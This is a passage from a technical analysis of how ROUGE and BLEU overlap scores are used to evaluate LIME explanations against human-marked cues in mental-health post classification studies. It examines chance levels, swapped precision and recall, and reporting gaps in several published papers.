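If the cue is the candidate and LIME's list is the reference, the two texts still share three words, but the denominators of precision and recall swap. ROUGE-1 precision becomes 3/4 and recall becomes 3/5. F1 is still 0.67 because swapping precision and recall doesn't change it.

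Swapping the candidate and reference lowers BLEU-1 from 0.60 to 0.58. The candidate now has four words and the reference five, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 5/4), or 0.78, and BLEU-1 is 0.75 × 0.78 = 0.58. The difference is small because the lengths are similar. If the list has ten words, including three from the cue, BLEU-1 is 0.30 in the proper direction and 0.75 × exp(1 − 10/4), or 0.17, when swapped.

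The candidate and the reference are easy to swap by mistake. The ROUGE function in TorchMetrics, a Python library, takes the candidate first, according to the documentation page *ROUGE Score*. Google's rouge-score package takes the reference first, as does the BLEU function in NLTK, a language toolkit. Code moved between libraries with different argument orders runs without an error but returns exchanged values.

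A reader can often detect the exchange from the published numbers. Since ROUGE-1 precision is m₁/k and recall is m₁/L,

precision / recall = (m₁/k) / (m₁/L) = L/k

In the example, precision divided by recall is 0.60/0.75 = 4/5. The shared count cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the two lengths and carries no information about the explanation. The ratio is the same for ROUGE-L, and for ROUGE-2 it is (L − 1)/(k − 1). If a paper reports comparing ten LIME words with cues of about four words, its ROUGE-1 precision should be about 0.4 times recall. If precision is 2.5 times recall, the paper has probably swapped the candidate and the reference.

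When scores are averaged over many posts with the same k, multiplying k by average precision and dividing by average recall gives an average cue length weighted by recall. If a second post has a cue of ten words that includes all five words of LIME's list, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Averaged over both posts, precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.625, which gives 5 × 0.80/0.625 = 6.4 words, while the plain average of the cue lengths is 7. The estimate is close enough to reveal swapped precision and recall or a wrongly reported k, but not to recover the exact length.

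### Longer and shorter lists

A researcher can also change the scores by choosing a different k. The table adds words in order of weight, starting with "lonely", and leaves out words with negative weights.

| k | Last word added | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lonely | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 3 | friends | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
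| 4 | feel | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | i | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 6 | again | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 8 | my, and | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The two-word, five-word and eight-word lists all have an F1 of 0.67, even though every word in the two-word list is from the cue and half the words in the eight-word list are not. The eight-word list scores higher on BLEU-1 than the two-word list because the brevity penalty cuts the shorter list's score by 63%.

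The penalty is hard to justify for a word list. A translation that is too short has left something out, but a five-word list is short because the researcher asked for five words. In the second post, all five listed words are correct, but the cue has ten words, so BLEU-1 is exp(1 − 10/5), or 0.37. The first post gets 0.60 even though two of its five listed words are wrong. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.67 for both posts.

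Recall alone, by contrast, favors long lists, because adding words never lowers it and a list of the whole post has a recall of 1. In their low self-esteem study, Garg and colleagues define an overlap measure of this kind as the number of words shared by the explanation and the cue, divided by the number of words in the cue. This equals ROUGE-1 recall when neither the list nor the cue repeats a word. It compares two classifiers fairly only if their lists have the same length.

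The highest F1 that a list of k words can reach against a cue of L words is 2 · min(k, L)/(k + L), which equals 1 only when k = L. For a cue of four words, the maximum is 0.89 with k = 5, 0.57 with LIME's default of ten words, and 0.33 with k = 20.

ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 also overlap heavily. When the list is at least as long as the cue, BLEU-1 is m₁/k and ROUGE-1 F1 is 2m₁/(k + L), so for given lengths each is a fixed multiple of the other. For *WellXplain*, Garg reports ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1, BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. For a single post, the first four follow from m₁, k and L. Only BLEU-2 also depends on which words are next to each other. This weakens Garg's argument that ROUGE and BLEU complement each other.

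### The chance level

Suppose someone picks k of the n word positions in a post at random. The cue covers L positions, so each pick has a probability of L/n of falling inside it, and the expected number of hits is kL/n. For fixed k and L, F1 is proportional to the number of hits. Replacing m₁ with kL/n in 2m₁/(k + L) gives the chance level:

expected F1 = 2kL / (n(k + L))

The chance level of precision is L/n and that of recall is k/n.

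In the running example, n = 12, k = 5 and L = 4, so the chance level is 40/108, or 0.37. This makes LIME's score of 0.67 much less impressive than it would be if the chance level were 0. In a post of 130 words, with the same k and L, the chance level is 40/1,170, or about 0.03, and only about one random list in seven would contain any word of the cue.

The formula also separates the three lists that tied at 0.67. The chance level is 0.22 for the list of two words, 0.37 for the list of five and 0.44 for the list of eight, so the shortest list beats chance by the widest margin.

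The next table shows the effect of both lengths in a short post and a long one, together with the highest F1 a list can reach.

| k | L | Chance level, n = 24 | Chance level, n = 130 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

With a four-word cue, lengthening the explanation from five words to ten raises the chance level by about 30% and lowers the highest possible score by more than a third. Doubling both lengths doubles the chance level. An F1 of 0.4 is about what random words would score in a 24-word post with k = L = 10, but it is roughly twelve times the chance level in a 130-word post with k = 5 and L = 4.

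Chance levels differ widely between real datasets. *WellXplain* has 3,092 posts containing 72,813 words, or about 24 words per post. Its cues average from 3.5 words for spiritual and emotional well-being to 5.5 for intellectual and vocational well-being. For k = 5, these averages give chance levels from 0.17 to 0.22. In *LonXplain*, whose posts are much longer, the chance level is 0.03. A classifier could therefore score much higher on *WellXplain* than on *LonXplain* even if its word lists were no better at identifying the evidence.

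Cue length can also distort comparisons within a dataset. In the low self-esteem study, annotators marked three kinds of cue in 465 posts: 6,514 words that showed low self-esteem (14.0 per post), 3,988 that described what had triggered the distress (8.6 per post), and 787 that described consequences such as suicidal thoughts (1.7 per post). Garg and colleagues rate a classifier more highly if its LIME words match the first kind better than the other two. But with k = 10, random words would score about four times as high against a cue of 14.0 words as against one of 1.7 words in a post of the same length. The raw scores would therefore favour the low self-esteem cues even if the classifier did not distinguish between the three kinds.

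The formula is approximate because it counts every word position, while LIME by default lists each distinct word once. The running example has eleven distinct words, and with n = 11 the chance level is 0.40 instead of 0.37. The relative gap is wider in long posts, which repeat more words. If a post of 135 words has 80 distinct ones, the chance level for k = 5 and L = 4 is 0.06 instead of 0.03. When a cue repeats words, the simplest solution is to draw a few thousand random lists and average their scores.

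The same simulation works for the other scores. For ROUGE-2 on lists sorted by position, a random list shares about (L − 1) · k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) word pairs with the cue. In a post of 130 words with k = 5 and L = 4, this gives an F1 of about 0.001. A ROUGE-2 of 0.05 can therefore be further above chance than a ROUGE-1 of 0.10, so comparing their raw values is pointless.

### Settings in the software

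Several choices remain after a researcher has fixed the variant, the word order and k. Papers often leave them out.

**Stop words.** NLTK's list of English stop words includes "i", "and", "my", "are", "out" and "again". The scores below are for the list sorted by position.

| Stop words removed from | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| neither text | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| the word list only | 0.75 | 0.33 |
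| both texts | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Removing stop words from both texts nearly triples ROUGE-2, because "alone" and "lonely" then become neighbours in the cue too. It also leaves only five words in the post ("friends", "tonight", "feel", "alone" and "lonely"), three of which belong to the cue. For a list of four words, the chance level rises from 0.37 to 0.69. The ROUGE-1 score also rises, but its margin over chance falls from 0.30 to 0.17. Lin found that leaving out stop words usually brought ROUGE closer to human judgements of summaries, but this may not hold for short posts, where removing them leaves few wrong words to pick.

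**Stemming.** TorchMetrics reduces words to their stems only if the user asks for it. Stemming helps with a cue like "Social awkward", in which the annotators changed the form of a word. When the cue is an exact quotation, stemming mainly adds matches for words from elsewhere in the post. For example, if the cue contains "feeling" and LIME lists "feel" from another sentence, stemming makes the two match.

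NLTK's BLEU function expects lists of words. If a researcher passes it two strings instead, it treats each letter and space as a word and returns a plausible score. In the running example, with the words ordered by weight, this mistake raises BLEU-1 from 0.60 to 0.74.

**Line breaks.** TorchMetrics lists two versions of ROUGE-L, rougeL and rougeLsum. The second is meant for summaries of several sentences. In Google's package, rougeLsum treats every line as a sentence, compares each line of the candidate with the reference and combines the matches. If a researcher prints LIME's words one per line, each word becomes a sentence, and the order of the list no longer affects the rougeLsum score. With its words printed this way in order of weight, the example scores 0.67 on rougeLsum and 0.22 on rougeL.

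Unsmoothed BLEU-4 is 0 for almost every short word list. Smoothing replaces zero counts with small positive ones. Of the several methods in NLTK, one replaces each zero match count with 0.1, and another adds 1 to the match count and to the total for every run length above one word. Without smoothing, BLEU-4 is 0 for the list in either order. Sorted by position, the list scores 0.13 with the first method and 0.38 with the second. Sorted by weight, it scores 0.07 and 0.32. Most of the 0.32 comes from the added 1s, since the list in that order shares no run of two or more words with the cue.

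**Several references.** LIME's list has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67 against the marks Ana made in the earlier example, 0.57 against Ben's and 0.55 against Cleo's. Software can report the best of these, as TorchMetrics does by default, or their average, 0.59. Some definitions take the highest precision and the highest recall separately. The highest precision is 0.6, from Ana's or Cleo's marks, and the highest recall is 1, from Ben's, which gives an F1 of 0.75, higher than the score against any single annotator. BLEU-1 rises to 0.80 because a word counts as correct if it occurs in any reference. *References Matter* (2025) finds that in summarisation, too, swapping one human reference for another changes scores and affects the ranking of models.

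Researchers usually compute ROUGE for each text and average the results. BLEU in its original form adds up the matches, n-grams and lengths of all texts, then applies the formula once. For the two posts with cues of four and ten words, the separate BLEU-1 scores average 0.48, while the pooled score is 0.54. Pooling can also hide the zero scores of individual posts, since one post with a matching word pair raises BLEU-2 above 0 for the whole collection. ROUGE averages are also ambiguous, but less so. The two F1 scores average 0.67, while an F1 computed from average precision and average recall is 0.70.

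*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that they routinely omit such details, which makes most of the reported scores impossible to reproduce. Differences in procedure were common and large enough to affect comparisons between papers, and thousands of papers used nonstandard packages with defects that produce wrong scores. Because authors rarely cite their software, a reader usually can't tell which scores are wrong.

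The tables in the low self-esteem study label their rows only "ROUGE" and "BLEU", without the variant, the value of k or any settings. For the running example, "ROUGE" could mean 0, 0.22, 0.29 or 0.67, even if the reader assumes F1 and no preprocessing. Making a score reproducible takes only two sentences, which have to state the package and its version, the variant, whether the number is precision, recall or F1, the value of k, the order of the words, the treatment of stop words and stems, any smoothing, and the method of averaging.

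### The precedent from reading comprehension

Garg and colleagues apply ROUGE and BLEU to LIME's output and cite *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) for this use. The paper is about programs that read passages and answer questions in full sentences. It proposes changes to both scores because the ordinary versions misjudge certain answers.

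ROUGE can give a high score to a sentence that negates the reference. "The radiation of wireless routers has an impact on people" and the same sentence with "no" in place of "an" share nine of ten words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.9. Extra words can also lower the score more than a correct answer raises it. Asked how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China, one program gave an answer that includes the correct "ten years" and has a ROUGE-L of 0.45. A shorter version without "which lasted ten years" doesn't answer the question but scores 0.53.

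Yang and colleagues therefore add a bonus to the counts. For yes-no questions, an answer gets extra matches if it agrees with the reference's position. For questions about names, dates or numbers, it gets extra matches for each correct item. Two annotators graded 2,500 answers from five systems on a scale from 1 to 5, and their grades correlated at 0.89. The automatic scores correlated much less strongly with the human grades.

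| Score | Single answers | Averages over 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L with bonus | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| BLEU-4 with bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The bonus improves ROUGE-L on both single answers and averages. It improves BLEU-4 on single answers but slightly worsens it on averages, which Yang and colleagues suspect is due to pooling the counts.

This is weak support for scoring word lists. The answers were sentences, so word order and length mattered, and the annotators graded how well each answer met the question's demand. The bonus also requires information that the low self-esteem dataset lacks, such as a position stated with each answer or a list of the items that a correct answer must contain. Without it, every matching word counts the same, which is the weakness Yang and colleagues set out to fix. For the dataset's cue "I'm not good",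 a list that matches only "good" gets the same credit as one that matches only "not".

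## What the published comparisons found, and how to read their tables

Five studies published between 2017 and 2024 show how researchers have used ROUGE and BLEU to score LIME on texts about mental health. Their models date from 2017 to 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to how LIME would perform on a current model. The tables are still worth reading closely, because readers can work out more from them than the papers do, and some of the numbers contradict the papers' conclusions.

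| Subject of the posts | Classifiers that LIME explains | Posts scored | ROUGE F1 for LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| crisis (2017) | a recurrent network | 200 | 0.54 |
| interpersonal risk factors (2023) | MentalBERT | positive posts in a test set of about 1,060 | 0.21 and 0.25 |
| loneliness (2023) | four recurrent networks | positive posts in the test data | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| well-being (2023) | seven BERT-type models | 100 | 0.42 to 0.49 |
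| low self-esteem (2024) | seven BERT-type models | about 90 | 0.20 to 0.28 (variant not stated) |

A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a text word by word. BERT is a neural network that Google pre-trained on general text, and others can train it further for their own tasks. MentalBERT is a version of BERT with extra pre-training on Reddit posts about mental health.

The scores in the last column don't show which explanations are better, because the crisis study expanded LIME's words into a phrase before scoring them, and the posts on well-being are so short that random words often match the human-marked cue.

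### Crisis messages

Kshirsagar and colleagues trained their classifiers on about 106,000 messages from Koko, roughly a fifth of which showed a crisis. At least three crowdworkers labelled each message, with over 95% agreement. The test set had 1,242 messages, including 200 that showed a crisis, and the researchers marked one phrase in each of the 200. They report no agreement figure for the phrases, so we don't know how well a second annotator's phrases would have scored.

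Kshirsagar and colleagues' network had an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and combines the words according to these weights. They could therefore choose the seed words for an explanation either by attention weight or with LIME. They expanded both sets of seeds into phrases with the same parser and rule.

| Seed words chosen by | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
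|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.360 | 0.605 | 0.406 | 0.309 |
| LIME | 0.492 | 0.745 | 0.536 | 0.413 |

The network and the messages are the same in both rows, so the gap of 0.13 in ROUGE-1 F1 comes from the choice of seed words. The gap is probably too large to be due to sampling chance. Even if the F1 of single messages had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is high for a score between 0 and 1, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.04. LIME's drawback was that it took up to a minute per explanation, while attention weights took almost no time.

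The LIME explanations for the two networks got nearly the same ROUGE scores, even though the network without attention detected crises better (an F1 of 0.80, against 0.76 for the network with attention).

Recall is about one and a half times precision in the LIME row, so we can infer that the generated phrases were about one and a half times as long as the marked ones. This fits the researchers' remark that the generated phrases often contained more than necessary.

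One of their sample messages shows how harsh the score can be. The marked phrase is just the message's last word, "Suicide". LIME's seeds led to "I have depression and anxiety", which scores 0. The attention seeds led to the same phrase with "Suicide" added, which has an F1 of 0.29. Both phrases score 0 on ROUGE-2 because a one-word marked phrase contains no word pairs.

Over all 200 messages, however, ROUGE-2 is high, at 77% of ROUGE-1. The parser returns an unbroken piece of the message, so when one word in that piece matches the cue, its neighbours often do too. The four later studies scored LIME's words without expanding them.

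### Two opposite results from what looks like one corpus

Garg and colleagues used LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, to explain MentalBERT's decisions on their dataset on interpersonal risk factors. For *LonXplain*, they used LIME to explain the decisions of four recurrent networks. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores as published.

| Task | Classifier | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
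|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not belonging | MentalBERT | LIME | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| not belonging | MentalBERT | SHAP | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| being a burden | MentalBERT | LIME | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| being a burden | MentalBERT | SHAP | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| loneliness | LSTM | LIME | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| loneliness | BiLSTM | LIME | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| loneliness | GRU | LIME | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
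| loneliness | BiGRU | LIME | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The two papers describe opposite patterns. Garg and colleagues point to high recall for the risk factors and suggest removing superfluous words, but for loneliness they point to high precision compared with recall. If both descriptions were right, LIME would list too many words for the risk factors and too few for loneliness.

The two datasets appear to contain the same posts. Both have 1,927 positive and 1,595 negative posts, although one paper labels them for not belonging and the other for loneliness. The cues for not belonging average 3.45 words, and the 6,647 cue words in *LonXplain* also come to 3.45 per positive post. Both papers illustrate their annotation rules with the same posts, including one about feeling lonely before Christmas and celebrating New Year with friends.

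Some details differ. Negative posts average about 97 words in *LonXplain* and 135 in the other dataset. Annotators agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.72 for loneliness and 0.79 for not belonging. *LonXplain* credits three experts with marking the cues, and the other paper credits three students. The texts may have been cleaned differently, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Either way, the two sets of scores are probably not independent evidence.

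Precision divided by recall is roughly the cue length divided by the list length, so readers can use the published scores to estimate how many words LIME listed. The estimate is approximate because the scores are averages.

| Scores | Precision / recall | Cue length | Implied list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| not belonging, LIME | 0.27 | 3.45 | 13 |
| being a burden, LIME | 0.39 | 4.04 | 10 |
| loneliness, four networks, as published | 3.8 to 4.2 | 3.45 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
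| loneliness, precision and recall exchanged | 0.24 to 0.26 | 3.45 | 13 to 14 |

The scores for the risk factors imply word lists close to LIME's default length of ten words, while the published loneliness scores imply lists of less than one word. Swapping precision and recall for loneliness makes the implied length nearly the same as for not belonging. The code for *LonXplain* therefore most likely passed the cue as the candidate and LIME's words as the reference.

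Precision could also be four times recall without any mistake if Garg and colleagues had kept only LIME's top word for each post. But that doesn't fit their description of LIME as finding text spans, or their discussion of a sample post, where they distinguish several passages that the network focused on or missed.

A reader of the published table would conclude that more than half of LIME's words lie inside the cue. With precision and recall swapped, the table shows that only about one in seven do, while the lists cover more than half of the cue's words. The swap leaves F1 unchanged and removes the contradiction between the papers, because LIME lists too many words in both.

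*LonXplain* labels its recall column "ROUGE-2 R", although the text refers only to ROUGE-1. The F1 values fit ROUGE-1 recall, so the label is probably a typo.

An F1 of 0.21 is better than it looks, because against a cue of 3.45 words, a list of 10 words can score at most 0.51 and a list of 13 words at most 0.42. Random words from the post would score between 0.04 and 0.07, depending on how many of the post's words are repeats. LIME's lists therefore score three to five times chance, and shorter lists might well have scored higher.

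### GPT-3 on the same corpus

In *InterPrompt*, Sathvik, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write out the label and the cue for each post in the risk-factor corpus. They compared the output with LIME's words for MentalBERT. Exact match is the share of posts for which the output and the cue are identical.

| | ROUGE-1, not belonging | Exact match, not belonging | ROUGE-1, being a burden | Exact match, being a burden |
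|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT with LIME | 0.22 | not given | 0.24 | not given |
| GPT-3, four sizes | 0.66 to 0.68 | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.73 |

GPT-3 appears to be about three times as good as LIME, but only GPT-3 had access to the annotators' cues, from which it learned how long cues should be and which words they tend to include. LIME could only identify which words changed MentalBERT's output.

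The two rows also seem to cover different posts. All eight exact-match scores that Sathvik and colleagues report for GPT-3 equal a whole number divided by 705, which is a fifth of the corpus. For example, 0.5787 is 408/705 and 0.7348 is 518/705. If they had scored only posts with a cue, the two risk factors would have different denominators, because 55% of the posts show the first factor and only 33% show the second, being a burden. The GPT-3 scores therefore probably include posts without a cue, for which correctly returning nothing would count as an exact match. About 475 of the 705 posts would have no cue for being a burden, and these could account for most of the 491 to 518 exact matches on that factor.

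The LIME scores, by contrast, are close to the 0.21 and 0.25 that Garg and colleagues obtained on positive posts alone. LIME always returns some words, so it would have scored 0 on any post without a cue. We can't tell from the table how large GPT-3's lead would be on the same posts.

Sathvik and colleagues give no ROUGE-L score for LIME because the words it selects lack continuity. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so the score can still be calculated, though the lack of continuity is a reason to expect a lower one.

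The classification results for MentalBERT are identical to those in the earlier paper, so both papers probably applied LIME to the same trained classifier. Yet the ROUGE-1 scores for the LIME explanations differ between the earlier paper and the later one, rising from 0.209 to 0.220 for not belonging and falling from 0.252 to 0.243 for being a burden. LIME's random sampling, a different test set or different settings could have caused the changes. Whatever the cause, a gap of 0.01 between two classifiers is too small to interpret.

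### Word lists against written passages in *WellXplain*

Garg also compares LIME with GPT-3 in *WellXplain* and concludes that large generative models are more reliable. Three students labelled each post separately, with a kappa of 0.74, and then chose the cues together. Three experts marked whether they agreed with the cues, with a kappa of 0.87. Garg drew 100 posts at random for the comparison. LIME supplied the words for seven BERT-type models, while GPT-3 generated its own text. The table shows five of the eleven rows.

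| | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with LIME | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa with LIME | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| MentalBERT with LIME | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Garg credits GPT-3 with the best precision, recall and F1, which is correct for precision and F1 but wrong for recall. The lowest recall of any model with LIME is 0.69, and the highest of any GPT-3 model is 0.59. The mistake matters because the paper defines reliability as the number of cue words that the explanation contains, divided by the number of words in the cue, which is the same as recall. By this definition, all seven models with LIME are more reliable than GPT-3.

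Much of GPT-3's lead on the other scores comes from the form of its output. The clearest case is BLEU-2, where Davinci scores 2.6 times as high as MentalBERT, although its BLEU-1 is only 14% higher. Dividing BLEU-2 by BLEU-1 and squaring the result removes the brevity penalty and gives p₂/p₁, the ratio of word-pair precision to single-word precision. The ratio is exact for a single post and approximate for averages.

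MentalBERT with LIME: (0.1456/0.3827)² = 0.14

GPT-3 Davinci: (0.3758/0.4361)² = 0.74

GPT-3 writes passages, so its correct words are usually next to each other, as they are in the cue, while LIME's are scattered through a list. This difference can account for almost all of the gap in BLEU-2, even if both methods find the same evidence.

Length also affects the highest F1 an explanation can reach. GPT-3's precision and recall are about equal, which implies that its passages are about as long as the cues. MentalBERT's precision and recall imply lists 1.8 times as long as the cues, or about eight words against 4.6. Even if a list of that length included every cue word, its F1 could not exceed roughly 0.71, while GPT-3's passages could reach 1.

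Longer lists also match more cue words by chance. At about 24 words per post, the chance level is 0.25 for MentalBERT's lists and 0.19 for passages of the cue's length. Two reasonable ways of allowing for this favour different methods.

| | F1 | Chance level | Highest possible F1 | Margin over chance | Margin as a share of the possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentalBERT with LIME | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
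| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.53 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

GPT-3 has the larger margin over chance, but LIME gets further towards the best score its list length allows. The raw lead of 0.05 is also small for a sample of 100 posts. If the F1 scores of individual posts had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.035, or less if the two methods tend to do well on the same posts. We can't tell from these figures which method finds the evidence better.

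A fairer comparison would cut LIME's list to the length of GPT-3's passage for each post and score only single words. Garg acknowledges that the different methods and architectures make a direct comparison difficult, but presents GPT-3's greater reliability as a key observation. MentalBERT and Davinci both classify posts with an accuracy of 0.7812.

RoBERTa has the highest recall in the table (0.85) but the lowest precision (0.320). Together, these scores imply a list of about twelve words, so RoBERTa's high recall may come from longer lists. Its BLEU-1 (0.365) is higher than its ROUGE-1 precision. This cannot happen when both are computed on the same words in a single post, so the two scores must use differently prepared words or different averaging.

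MentalBERT's score of 0.49 is also more than twice the 0.21 for loneliness, but 0.49 is only twice its chance level, while 0.21 is at least three times its own chance level.

### Low self-esteem: three kinds of cue

The other studies test whether LIME's words match the evidence for a label. In the low self-esteem study, Garg and colleagues also test which kind of evidence the words match: indicators of low self-esteem, triggers or consequences. They argue that a good classifier should rely mainly on the indicators.

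Unlike a single overlap score, this design lets readers check the results for one kind of cue against those for another. The three comparisons use the same posts and word lists, so the choice of k affects all of them.

In *LoST*, Garg, Gaur and colleagues (2023) labelled 3,251 Reddit posts for low self-esteem without marking any cues. The 2024 study has 2,174 posts from the same two forums and the same weeks. Three students together marked the cues in the 465 positive posts. Two experts then judged each cue acceptable or unacceptable, with a kappa of 0.68 for triggers, 0.72 for indicators and 0.69 for consequences.

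An indicator has to express the writer's own view. "I am not funny" counts, but not when it follows "my friends think". A word list containing "not" and "funny" would look the same in both cases, so the score cannot show whether a classifier has learned this distinction.

Garg and colleagues trained seven BERT-type models, explained their predictions with LIME, and scored the words in those explanations against each kind of cue. The last column divides the score for indicators by the sum of the other two scores, a ratio they calculate for BERT and MentalBERT.

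| Classifier | Indicators | Triggers | Consequences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.277 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 2.36 |
| ALBERT | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.036 | 1.64 |
| DistilBERT | 0.247 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 2.10 |
| DeBERTa | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 2.13 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.205 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 1.86 |
| PsychBERT | 0.231 | 0.095 | 0.031 | 1.84 |
| MentalBERT | 0.261 | 0.082 | 0.016 | 2.67 |

The absolute scores are hard to interpret without k, the ROUGE variant or a random baseline. The ratios are more informative, provided they reflect more than the length of the cues.

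### How much cue length explains

Random words would also match the indicators best, because these are the longest cues. For ROUGE-1 F1, the chance level is proportional to L/(k + L) when k and the length of the post are fixed. With k = 10 and average lengths of 14.0 words for indicators, 8.6 for triggers and 1.7 for consequences, the chance ratio is

(14.0/24.0) / (8.6/18.6 + 1.7/11.7) = 0.58 / (0.46 + 0.14) = 0.96

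The last step uses unrounded values. BERT's ratio of 2.36 is about two and a half times as high, so cue length alone does not explain the result.

The conclusion holds for any k, not only the guessed value of 10. The chance ratio rises with k but never exceeds 6,514/(3,988 + 787), or 1.36, the ratio of the total numbers of marked words. For ROUGE-1 precision it is 1.36 at any k, and for recall it is lower. All seven classifiers have ratios above 1.36.

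Missing cues don't change much either. Judging by the percentages in the paper, about 85% of the 465 posts contain a trigger and 41% contain a consequence. If a post without a cue counts as 0, the chance ratio for k = 10 rises to 1.07.

The words LIME selects therefore come disproportionately from the indicators. This is expected of a classifier that has learned its task, because the annotators based the label on such statements. But the calculation uses average lengths, and a random baseline computed for each post would be better evidence.

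The ratio is less suitable for ranking the classifiers. Garg and colleagues call MentalBERT more robust than BERT because its ratio is higher. But BERT's words match the indicators better and the triggers less, and both results favour BERT. MentalBERT leads only because its score for consequences is 0.016, compared with 0.042 for BERT. If the test set resembles the whole dataset, fewer than 40 of its positive posts contain a consequence.

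### The columns for "true positives" and "true negatives"

The paper also splits each score into "TP" (true positives) and "TN" (true negatives). In a test for low self-esteem, a true negative is a post that the classifier correctly labels as free of it. But the numbers point to a different group. BERT's indicator scores are 0.3128 for TP, 0.1985 for TN and 0.2773 for all samples. If the last is a weighted average of the other two, the weight of the TP posts is

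(0.2773 − 0.1985) / (0.3128 − 0.1985) = 0.689

BERT's recall as a classifier is 0.6889. Recall is the share of positive posts that the classifier finds, so the posts in the other column must be the positive posts it missed (false negatives), and "all samples" means all positive posts.

| Classifier | Weight of the TP column | Recall as a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| ALBERT | 0.655 | 0.656 |
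| DistilBERT | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| DeBERTa | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| MentalBERT | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| PsychBERT | 1.017 | 0.522 |

The agreement for six classifiers leaves little doubt about this reading. PsychBERT is the exception, because its weight is above 1, which is impossible. All six of its TP entries, three for ROUGE and three for BLEU, are identical to ClinicalBERT's, which suggests a copying error. Calculating the TP score for indicators from PsychBERT's recall and its other two columns gives about 0.264, instead of the published 0.2304.

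All seven recall values are multiples of 1/90, such as 62/90 for BERT, so the explanation scores probably come from about 90 posts, close to the 89 positive test posts mentioned in the text. With so few posts, BERT's lead of 0.016 over MentalBERT on indicators is weak evidence of a real difference.

Garg and colleagues observe that indicator scores are consistently higher for TP than for TN, and take this as a sign that the models recognise the important cues when they classify correctly. With the corrected label, the ROUGE scores show that LIME's words match the indicators better in posts the classifier detects than in posts it misses. This is plausible, but the BLEU scores do not show it consistently, since four of the seven classifiers have higher BLEU scores for the missed posts.

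The posts BERT missed still have a ROUGE of 0.20, almost two-thirds of the score for those it detected. Perhaps BERT gave weight to the right words but not enough to change its decision. LIME's word list may also include words that counted against the label, if Garg and colleagues kept the default setting, which ranks words by absolute weight.

The split also affects another of their findings, that classifiers whose explanations match the indicators tend to perform better. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between the indicator score and classification F1 is 0.71. Part of this correlation arises from how the score is averaged, because a classifier with higher recall has more detected posts in its average, and these have higher ROUGE scores. With only the detected posts, and the reconstructed value for PsychBERT, the correlation falls to 0.57. With seven models, neither correlation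 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### The second dataset and the conclusions

To test the classifiers on unfamiliar posts, Garg and colleagues annotated the first 200 posts of Dreaddit, a Reddit dataset on stress, in the same way.

| Classifier | Indicators | Triggers | Consequences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.176 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 1.80 |
| ALBERT | 0.186 | 0.153 | 0.026 | 1.04 |
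| DistilBERT | 0.129 | 0.057 | 0.027 | 1.55 |
| DeBERTa | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.097 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.85 |
| PsychBERT | 0.231 | 0.144 | 0.035 | 1.29 |
| MentalBERT | 0.223 | 0.105 | 0.021 | 1.76 |

All seven ratios are lower than on the first dataset. The classifiers may have relied less on indicators, but this is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the indicator lengths for these posts. Shorter indicators would lower the ratios even if the classifiers behaved as before.

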